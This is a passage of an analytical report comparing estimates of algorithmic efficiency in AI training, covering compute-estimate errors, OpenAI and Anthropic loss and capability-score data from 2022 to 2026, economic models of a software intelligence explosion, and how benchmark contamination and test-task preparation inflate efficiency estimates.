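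Scher uses the term "catch-up progress" for how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls. It may be faster than progress at the frontier, because later developers know that the capability is possible and can train on the outputs of the first model to reach it. Ho and colleagues exclude models known to be distilled in their main analysis, while Scher includes them, arguing that developers will normally use existing models to train new ones. Distillation doesn't seem to explain much of the gap between the two estimates, though, since including distilled models barely changed Ho and colleagues' result.

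### Errors in the compute figures

Most developers of leading models keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it from clues such as prices, speed and available hardware. Scher's method selects the models with the least compute, so random errors in these estimates do not cancel out. A model with underestimated compute is especially likely to set the trend. Early versions of the analysis gave a gain of about 200 times a year because of wrong figures for a couple of small models.

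Scher corrected those and left out the least certain estimates. Restricting the analysis further to compute figures that Epoch AI marks as confident lowers the median from 16 to 13, while including every estimate raises it to 70.

Missing data can also make the decline in compute look steeper by starting the series from a model that used more compute than necessary. GPT-4 is the first model in Scher's data to pass the thresholds of 5, 10, 15 and 20, but weaker models had probably passed some of them earlier with less compute. At the top of the scale, OpenAI's o1 would have reached Grok 3's level before Grok 3 did, plausibly with less compute, but it had no reliable compute estimate.

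For the newest models, the error may be in the opposite direction. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP and that public estimates had typically been too high, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms and not just more compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

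In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong user backslashN (2026) writes that the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP includes post-training and that many of the models used considerably less. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the compute of frontier models, replies that the statement covers most of the year's models but not all, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Nesov had previously guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and now considers a figure about a quarter of that.

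An error of that size can hide most of a year's progress. Suppose a 2025 model used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its 2026 successor scores 0.55 units higher. Outsiders think the successor used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but it really used 7.5 × 10²⁵. With k at 0.4:

| | With the public estimate | With the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | 10 times | 2.5 times |
| Compute the 2025 methods would need for the new score | 7.1 × 10²⁶ | 7.1 × 10²⁶ |
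| Compute the 2026 model used | 3 × 10²⁶ | 7.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Efficiency gain | 2.4 | 9.5 |

The compute estimate is four times too high, which makes the estimated efficiency gain four times too small. The analyst credits extra compute with improvements that came from better methods. If the models were two years apart, this error would halve the estimated annual efficiency gain.

If outsiders overestimated the compute of both models by the same factor, the errors would cancel, but if they overestimated only the older model's compute, progress would look too fast. Kaplan's statement therefore doesn't imply that every published rate is too low. It concerns 2026 models, while the data of Ho and colleagues and of Scher end in 2025. It may also be weak evidence about other developers, since McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than they do. The 10²⁶ figure is an upper limit for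 most of the models, not a measurement of any one, so it can set only a minimum for the efficiency gain.

The disclosure matters for rules based on training compute. McCandlish argues that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss highly capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for models from large developers, although the company expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most of its competitors.

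### How much of the spread comes from the metric

The main estimates of annual progress in training compute are:

| Source | Metric | Period | Models | Does post-training count? | Annual efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on Wikipedia and newspaper text | 2012–2023 | 231 published models | No | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss on web text | 2012–2023 | Small models, extrapolated to 2023 scale | No | 2.1 |
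| *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | Time to reach GPT-2's loss | 2019–2026 | Models that match GPT-2 | No | About 2.5 |
| Patel and Han | Average of ten easy benchmarks | 2019–2025 | Small models, retrained | No | 1.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main estimate | Composite score | 2023–2025 | Most capable models | Yes | 6 (1 to 50) |
| The same, k from all models | Composite score | 2023–2025 | Most capable models | Yes | 2.7 (1.1 to 6.5) |
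| The same, with release date | Composite score | 2023–2025 | All models with compute estimates | Yes | 20 (7 to 40) |
| The same, equal capability | Composite score | 2023–2025 | Models using the least compute | Yes | 10 (2 to 400) |
| Scher | Average of ten benchmarks | 2023–2025 | Models using the least compute | Yes | 16 to 60 |

The third row comes from a fall of 700 times over seven years.

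The method of calculation matters at least as much as the metric. Ho and colleagues applied different methods to one set of composite scores and got central estimates from 2.7 to 20, a factor of seven, while their main estimate is only about twice the loss-based rate from 2024. Progress in the table appears to be slower when measured by loss than by capability scores, but Patel and Han used benchmarks and got the lowest rate of all, for small models without post-training.

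Post-training probably accounts for much of the difference that comes from the metric. Ho and Berg put the gain from reasoning training at roughly a factor of ten in pretraining compute. Spread over two and a half years, that is a factor of 2.5 a year. Multiplying this by the loss-based rate of 2.7 gives 6.8, close to the main estimate of 6. The match is partly luck, because the estimate for reasoning is so uncertain. Still, the two rates need not conflict, because loss leaves out an improvement that was large enough to explain the gap.

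No study in the table calculated a rate from both loss and a composite score for the same models, so the effect of the metric can't be separated precisely from other causes. A reasonable guess is that the choice of metric changes the annual rate by a factor of two or three. Most of the gap between 2.7 and 60 would then come from other causes, especially the choice of models, the slope k and the compute figures.

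### Old tasks done more cheaply and new tasks

Economists use these rates to study whether AI could speed up its own development. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that a single measure of progress combines efficiency and capability, which should be kept separate. In the paper's model, efficiency is how much AI research a unit of compute can do on tasks AI already performs, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can perform.

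The usual economic model treats efficiency and capability as interchangeable. This implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better research than a leading scientist, which Tadepalli finds implausible. In the new model, a software-driven intelligence explosion, meaning progress that keeps accelerating with no additional compute or human researchers, requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, developers have to spread the same compute over more and more tasks.

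A composite score rises with both efficiency and capability. If a model writes better code for the same compute, Tadepalli counts this as efficiency, treating better work on an existing task as equivalent to the same work done with less compute. If it can complete a week-long project that earlier models always failed, that is capability. Converting the whole rise in the score into compute therefore makes new capability look like a drop in the compute needed for old tasks.

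Tadepalli also measures efficiency mainly by inference compute, which determines how many automated researchers a developer can run. In Tadepalli's preferred estimate, the inference compute needed for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year, after removing the effect of better hardware. This estimate rests on a small set of open models, so Tadepalli pools it with three estimates based on training and gets a factor of about 2.5 a year.

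The test for efficiency compares this rate with the growth of research effort. Measured in natural logarithms, efficiency grows by 0.92 a year and research staff by 0.86, so the ratio is

$$r_E = \frac{0.92}{0.86} = 1.07.$$

The condition requires a ratio above 1, which means efficiency must improve by more than about 2.4 times a year. Several rates in the table above are close to that threshold. The rate of 2.1 from Gundlach and colleagues would give a ratio of 0.86, and the loss-based rate of 2.7 would give 1.15. The composite-score rate of 6 would give 2.1, but it is the wrong rate to use here because it includes some progress that belongs under capability in the model.

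Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Treating METR's tasks as a stand-in for research work, Tadepalli estimates from their lengths that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Only 46% of the growth in time horizon counts towards the result, because the rest came from more compute. The capability ratio is 3.45, well above the 1 that the model requires.

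Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs over plausible ranges, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

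*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* takes a different approach and uses ECI directly. In its model, better algorithms affect later progress by changing how hard the next improvement is to find and by producing more capable models that help with the research. Progress accelerates without additional resources if, through these two effects combined, a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency speeds up further improvement by more than 1%.

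The paper estimates that this would require each additional ECI point to raise research productivity by at least 15%. A rough calculation from the speed-ups that AI engineers report gives only about 9% since the launch of coding agents, though the paper notes that the effect has been growing.

The capability gained from doubling algorithmic efficiency also depends on the slope k. With the average k of Ho and colleagues and about 24 ECI points to one of their units, a doubling adds about 2.8 ECI points at fixed compute. If each point makes researchers 9% more productive, the doubling would make them about 27% more productive. With the lower k of the Llama 3.1 family, a doubling adds only 2 points, which would raise productivity by about 19%. A low k implies that past efficiency gains were large but that each doubling adds less capability, so a high annual rate of efficiency gains is not by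 itself evidence of a strong feedback loop.

Growth in compute complicates the calculation further, because some methods save more compute at larger scales. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the efficiency gain is about 3.3. At the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain is only 2.5, because the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the 2026 methods.

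The lower figure is the right one for predicting what would happen if compute stopped growing. Davidson thinks the correction is usually small, because companies probably compare their methods every few months, before compute has grown much. The correction would be much larger for a study that measures an old invention at today's scale. Companies could settle how large it is by publishing both calculations for successive models, as Davidson asks.

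## Loss and capability scores of the same models at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2022 to 2026

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published enough data to compare loss and a composite capability score for the same models. Loss has fallen and capability scores have risen at both companies, but often at different times. One of OpenAI's largest gains in score came while the loss of its models hardly changed.

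### OpenAI's losses

Pachocki published the pretraining loss (also called base-model log-perplexity) of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured it on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, and 0.732 for an unreleased model. At these losses, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a 37% chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra gave it 47%.

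The loss fell very unevenly. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, but Don't Worry About the Vase points out that it then changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025, which reached 0.876. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, but GPT-5.5 was only about level with GPT-4.5, so most of the drop to 0.761 came after GPT-5.5.

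OpenAI also reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and it expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI therefore observed the link to mathematics only afterwards, and its forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 has little support except the trend.

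### Anthropic's losses

Kaplan published Anthropic's losses in response to OpenAI's. The table lists the values that 机器之心 reports, along with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of ECI. 机器之心 dates Claude Fable 5.2 to September, but Anthropic announced its release on November 9, so the table uses November. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is a common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

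| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
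| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

These losses are much lower than OpenAI's, but they don't show that Anthropic's models are better. Claude 1, from 2023, has less than half the loss of GPT-6.2 Astra, which is far more capable. The two companies tested on different text, and some text is easier to predict. Their tokenizers may also differ. Changing the unit can also have a large effect. At four bytes per token, GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 per token would be 0.19 per byte.

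OpenAI's loss fell by 16% from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's fell by 15% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5.2. Comparing percentages corrects for a difference in units but not for a difference in irreducible loss. If most of the loss on one company's text is irreducible but most of the other's is not, the same percentage decline represents much more progress for the first company.

The shapes of the loss curves are easier to compare. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The change may be less clear at Anthropic partly because its loss kept declining before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

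The endpoints in the table support the cautious reading. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.025 a year from there to Mythos Preview, and 0.022 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. If the November internal model replaces Fable 5.2 as the endpoint, the last rate rises to 0.043. That figure probably overstates the acceleration, because it compares a released model with one not yet released. The August internal model nearly matched Fable 5.2's loss three months before Fable 5.2 came out.

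### Equal losses with unequal scores

Anthropic also calculated AECI scores for OpenAI's released models. The table sets them beside OpenAI's losses and the public ECI scores from Epoch AI.

| Model | Date | Loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
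| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 | |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The public ECI ranks the models in the same order, so Anthropic's choice of internal benchmarks does not explain the order. Noise is also an unlikely explanation, since the ECI intervals for GPT-4.5 (131 to 139) and o3 (144 to 149) do not overlap.

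Reinforcement learning for reasoning is the obvious explanation, because it improves answers without changing the base model's loss. Anthropic's three Sonnet models show the same effect, since they share the same loss but their scores rise from 130 to 140.5. Most of that gain came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first model with extended thinking.

A smaller reversal appears among Anthropic's recent models. The August 2026 internal model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 versus 0.243) but scored 1.6 points lower on AECI. It also scored 3.6 points lower than Fable 5.2, which had nearly the same loss. Benchmark noise could explain gaps this small, though an early internal model may also have had less post-training than a finished product.

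One way to summarize the relation is to divide the gain in AECI by the fall in loss:

| From | To | Fall in loss | Points gained | Points per 0.01 of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | o3 | 0.002 | 22 | 110 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | 0.028 | 10 | 3.6 |
| o3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.141 | 27.4 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.143 | 49.4 | 3.5 |

The ratio of 110 is high because almost all of the gain came from something other than lower loss. Lowering the loss of GPT-4o by 0.01 would certainly not have added 110 points. The ratio is also imprecise, because the fall in loss is so small that rounding alone puts the ratio anywhere between about 73 and 220.

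The step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 is probably the best guide to the value of pretraining, since neither is a reasoning model. Its ratio of 3.6 points per 0.01 of loss may still be too high, because OpenAI also had nine months to improve its post-training. The average ratio from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra is almost the same, partly by coincidence, but it shows that the extreme ratios come from looking at short periods. OpenAI first gained many points with almost no change in loss, then had a large fall in loss with a fairly modest gain in points.

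Loss and score moved together more regularly in Anthropic's 2026 models. Each 0.01 drop in loss came with a gain of about 7 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, and about 6 points from Fable 5.2 to the November internal model. These ratios aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because a 0.01 drop is a different amount of improvement on each company's text. The companies' scores aren't precisely comparable either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public configuration. Fable 5.2's three-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore come from the test settings.

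### The 2024 acceleration in capability scores

Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score nearly doubled starting in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons showed a 40% acceleration starting in October 2024. It also reports that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

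OpenAI's loss barely changed during a period when its capability scores rose by more than 20 points. It was about 0.91 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 0.904 for GPT-4o in May 2024 and 0.902 for o3 in April 2025. Anyone tracking only the loss would have seen almost no progress, apart from GPT-4.5.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began that year and is still running, breaks the trend down by company. The 2024 acceleration turns out to be mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no speed-up in 2024 but a similar one, again of about a factor of two, in late 2025. So the frontier did not accelerate twice. Each company sped up once, and whichever was ahead at the time set the overall trend. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may have been the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving a year or so later than at OpenAI.

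The losses suggest that this is only part of the explanation. OpenAI's loss stayed flat during its 2024 speed-up, but Anthropic's fell from 0.279 to 0.250 between February 2025 and April 2026, so better pretraining probably contributed to Anthropic's later speed-up. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots a METR graph of AECI scores on which Anthropic's later trend rises by about 29 points a year. A one-time jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fit the data quite well. If this second description is right, part of the apparent speed-up was a one-time jump to a new family of models.

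### The 2026 break in OpenAI's loss

In 2026, loss at OpenAI started to fall much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted the series with two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a factor between about four and ten.

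The ratio is so uncertain partly because the earlier rate is low and depends on which models count. Another approach is to compare only record lows. Loss fell by 0.114 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5 in almost three years, or about 0.04 a year. It fell by 0.115 from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra in about 21 months, or 0.07 a year. By this measure the pace less than doubled, although the second figure averages a long period of little progress and a very rapid fall at the end.

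The data points are also not fully independent. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, probably because OpenAI built both on the same or nearly the same base model. A fit that counts them separately gives extra weight to a single pretraining effort.

METR found no break in ECI or in MCI, its own composite score, when loss began to fall faster. If lower loss makes models more capable, the faster decline should have some effect on these scores. If 0.01 of loss is worth 1 to 2 points, it should add 13 to 27 points a year, roughly doubling or tripling the trend of 14 points a year.

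The absence of a break in the scores is less certain than the break in the loss, because benchmark results are noisy and there were only nine months of data after the breakpoint. A change at one company may also not show up in the best score across all developers. On the public ECI, OpenAI went from 146.8 with o3 to 152.0 with GPT-5.2 eight months later, or about 8 points a year. GPT-6.2 Astra came out eleven months after GPT-5.2 and scored 176.4 on AECI. The two indices differ by at most 2.2 points on the four older OpenAI models in the table, so Astra was probably at least 15 points above GPT-5.2. OpenAI's own scores may have risen faster in 2026, but this comparison mixes two indices, and the public interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 149 to 157.

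### Could the break be a measurement artifact?

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of how the company measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase describes this as unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small.

Sampling error is unlikely to be the cause. OpenAI tested every model on the same text, so an unusually hard passage raises the loss of all of them. Much of the error cancels when one compares models, and a fall of 0.141 is large.

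The models also used different tokenizers, and the published losses may not correct for this. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, while GPT-4o used o200k, which has a vocabulary about twice as large. If o200k divides OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be an improvement of more than 0.05, most of which would not appear on the curve.

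This could make OpenAI's progress before 2026 look too slow and the later acceleration too sharp. But it doesn't explain the fall in loss in 2026. A change of tokenizer alone could lower the loss from 0.902 to 0.761 only if it split the same code into about 19% more tokens, and a larger vocabulary would normally produce fewer.

The choice of text could matter more. If OpenAI put more or better code into its training data in 2026, its models would become much better at predicting its codebase without improving as much on a broad set of benchmarks. That would explain why there is a break in the loss but not in the scores. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix among the unglamorous things laboratories can still improve.

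Ivanov's result for open models hardly depended on whether the test text was code, which is some evidence against this explanation. But other companies made those models, and none of the models had a comparable break in its loss. OpenAI could test the explanation by publishing the same series for ordinary prose.

### Delayed advances arriving together

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that mostly public information can explain the break. According to this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then solved the problem with a model code-named Spud, which appeared around March 2026, close to the breakpoint in METR's fit. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

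Meanwhile, OpenAI had built far more computing capacity than its pretraining runs used. Once the runs worked, it could increase their size several times in quick succession. There was enough time for this, since gw infers a gap of five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outside estimates suggest that the largest training runs last three to four months. gw considers this account the default explanation, though not a certain one, and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

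The fall from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra was 0.141. How much of it a two-year backlog could explain depends on what OpenAI's normal pace would have been. Two missed years would account for only 0.044 at METR's earlier rate of 0.022 a year, about 0.08 in total at the pace of the record lows up to GPT-4.5, and the whole fall at the pace between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which was about 0.08 a year. METR's earlier rate is probably too low here because it includes the years in which OpenAI was stuck. A backlog could therefore plausibly explain half the fall or more, and larger training runs could explain the rest.

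This explanation also fits the difference between the two companies. Anthropic's loss kept declining before 2026, so the company had a smaller backlog to release, and its curve bends less than OpenAI's.

If the explanation is right, the loss should start falling more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog and the spare compute. The decline had not obviously slowed by November 2026, since the unreleased model's loss was another 0.029 below that of GPT-6.2 Astra. At 0.156 a year, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, but at 0.022 a year it would take 17 months. OpenAI's losses in 2027 should show fairly quickly whether the faster pace is lasting.

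### How well models use output tokens

A backlog explains why the loss fell but not why capability scores didn't rise faster. On December 5, three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a METR note, which received less review than METR's research reports. According to Techkoll, their hypothesis is that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use many output tokens to work through a problem. Improving the use of tokens can raise benchmark scores even when the loss barely changes. In this account, OpenAI's models have differed over time in the balance between these two abilities, and both ECI and MCI let models use output tokens flexibly.

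This accounts well for 2024 and 2025, when o1 and o3 learned to reason at length and the loss stayed flat. For 2026, it needs an additional condition. Assume again that 0.01 of loss is worth 1 point by itself:

| Period | Points gained | Points from lower loss | Remaining points | Remaining points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o3 (11 months) | 22 | 0.2 | 21.8 | 24 |
| o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra (19 months) | 27.4 | 14.1 | 13.3 | 8 |

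OpenAI's progress in using tokens would have had to slow to about a third of its earlier rate as its pretraining improved. If a 0.01 drop in loss is worth 1.9 points, lower loss explains all of the gain in the later period, and better use of tokens explains none of it. If the drop is worth 3.6 points, as the GPT-4.5 data suggest, OpenAI's models would have had to get much worse at using tokens, which is implausible.

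So the hypothesis holds only if a lower loss raises capability scores fairly little, or if progress in reasoning slowed just as the loss began to fall faster. Either could be true. The first large-scale use of reinforcement learning may have brought gains that later rounds could not repeat, and a company that puts its researchers and compute into pretraining has less of both for everything else. The hypothesis is untested, but one test would be to give every OpenAI model the same limit on output tokens and see whether the scores then follow the loss more closely.

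### Why these curves do not give an efficiency rate

Both companies plotted loss against time, which doesn't separate the effects of better methods from those of more compute. Raschka welcomed OpenAI's data but wished for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

Uncertainty about the irreducible loss, E, adds to the problem. On the Chinchilla curve, the compute needed to reach a loss L is proportional to (L − E)^(−6.5). The exponent comes from web text, and nobody outside OpenAI knows E for its code, so the table gives rough results for GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra at three values of E.

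| Assumed irreducible loss | Compute GPT-4.5's methods would need to reach 0.761, as a multiple of what they used | Efficiency gain if actual compute doubled | Efficiency gain if actual compute grew tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.6 | 33 | 17 | 3.3 |

The same two losses are compatible with methods having become 17 times as efficient or less than half as efficient. Disclosing training compute would remove the difference between the last two columns. To narrow the difference between the rows, OpenAI would also have to train several models of different sizes with one recipe and measure their losses on the same code.

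Kaplan gives a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, but this limit can't be matched to the individual losses on the curve. Fable 5.2 could have reached a loss of 0.237 with more compute than Fable 5, the same amount, or less, and each possibility would imply a different efficiency gain.

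## How losses and scores can mislead or be manipulated

AI developers have commercial reasons to make their models look as capable as possible, but a limit on AI development would give them reasons to make their models look less capable. They can easily distort benchmark scores in either direction. They can also easily worsen a model's loss on private text, but it is hard to improve that loss without making a better model.

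### Leaked questions and preparation for a test

A benchmark score overstates a model's ability if the test questions have leaked into its training data, because the model may remember the answers. The score can also mislead when the developer trained the model on similar material, such as thousands of other multiple-choice questions, even if none of it came from the test.

Even a small leak of test questions into the training data can distort an estimate of algorithmic efficiency. If 10% of the questions leaked and the model remembers all their answers, a model with a true accuracy of 60% scores 64%. If tenfold more compute adds 20 points in that range, the leak looks like a 1.6-fold efficiency gain. At a true accuracy of 90%, the leak adds only 1 point, but if tenfold more compute adds only 2 points there, the leak looks like a 3.2-fold gain.

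Developers can search their training data for leaked test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from benchmarks including GSM8K and several versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. The search covered identical passages, near-duplicates and paraphrased tasks. Such a search can find copies, but the training tasks will still generally resemble the test because they are meant to teach the model that kind of work.

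### Older and newer models with equal preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this resemblance matters. They divided 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, into those trained before and after November 2023. Around then, developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining. They modelled accuracy A as

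$$A = r + \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N,$$

where r is the chance level, C is pretraining compute, c_e is the point at which scores start to rise, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The newer models' lead at equal compute is therefore θ.

Newer models led older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task data and tested them again. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The lead fell to 0.5 points on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones fairly little, which suggests that the newer models had already been trained on plenty of similar material.

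They also created the lead artificially by fine-tuning only some copies of the older models. Those copies scored 8.6 points higher than the others on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. After both groups received the full fine-tuning, the difference fell to 0.6 points.

Changing the question format helped to separate preparation from leaks. In MMLU's usual format, the prompt lists all the options and the model picks one. The "cloze" prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation.

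| Benchmark | Newer models' lead, cloze | Newer models' lead, multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Newer models probably had not mainly memorized MMLU's answers, because they should then have kept some of their lead in the cloze format. They also gained a large lead on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag when those tests switched to multiple choice. The most likely explanation is that newer models were better at multiple-choice questions in general, not that they knew more.

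This ability may also explain part of the flat stretch on MMLU, where small models score at chance. Among the older models, scores started to rise at about 10²² FLOP, or at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP after fine-tuning on 64,000 examples. Some of the small models apparently had relevant knowledge but could not use it in MMLU's format.

### The effect on efficiency estimates

If ten times more compute adds 20 points, a 7.3-point lead looks like a 2.3-fold efficiency gain, and a 19.1-point lead looks like a 9-fold gain. The 0.5 points left after fine-tuning correspond to only a 1.06-fold gain. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead measured the area between two curves, the best scores at each level of compute before November 2023 and the best scores since. Giving the models the same fine-tuning reduced that area about sixfold on MMLU and fivefold on GSM8K.

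A gain near 1 is surprisingly low, given that loss-based estimates put progress at about 2.7 times a year. One reason is that developers increasingly trained on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, which uses training compute less efficiently. Llama 3 8B, for example, closely matches Llama 2 70B, which used similar pretraining compute. By the Chinchilla formula, a model with Llama 2 70B's balance of size and data should need only about half as much compute to reach the same loss as Llama 3 8B. The match therefore suggests that better methods or data offset a roughly twofold disadvantage for Llama 3 8B, which a comparison at equal training compute doesn't reveal.

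The study covers open models up to 2024, so it can't show how much of the recent progress at the frontier comes from preparation. The researchers found similar results for base models and for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. They also found signs of the problem on five harder benchmarks, including GPQA and the hardest level of MATH. Combining many benchmarks into a composite score would not solve the problem if developers prepared for most of them.

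### Whether preparation counts as progress

A developer could reply that teaching a model useful skills is the purpose of training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues largely agree and consider the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organizers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes adopted it.

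The reply is more convincing for GSM8K than for MMLU. Someone who wants help with arithmetic problems benefits directly from a model that was trained on them, but few people need a model that is good at choosing between options A and D. The cloze results also suggest that the newer models' advantage on MMLU reflected little extra knowledge.

Preparation also takes very little compute. Three passes through the math data come to about 600 million tokens, or 0.03% of the 2 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 2. The new recipe has a large efficiency gain on these tasks if the old recipe omits this step, but with the step included, the old recipe's models nearly match the newer ones at equal compute. Both calculations are legitimate, but only the one that includes preparation is a reasonable guide to progress on tasks for which nobody has prepared the model.

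Giving models the same fine-tuning also makes their loss and benchmark scores agree more closely. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, with and without fine-tuning on each benchmark's training questions. Fine-tuning raised the share of model pairs that two benchmarks typically ranked in the same order from about 76% to about 88%. For base models, perplexity before fine-tuning also predicted the ranking of scores afterwards.

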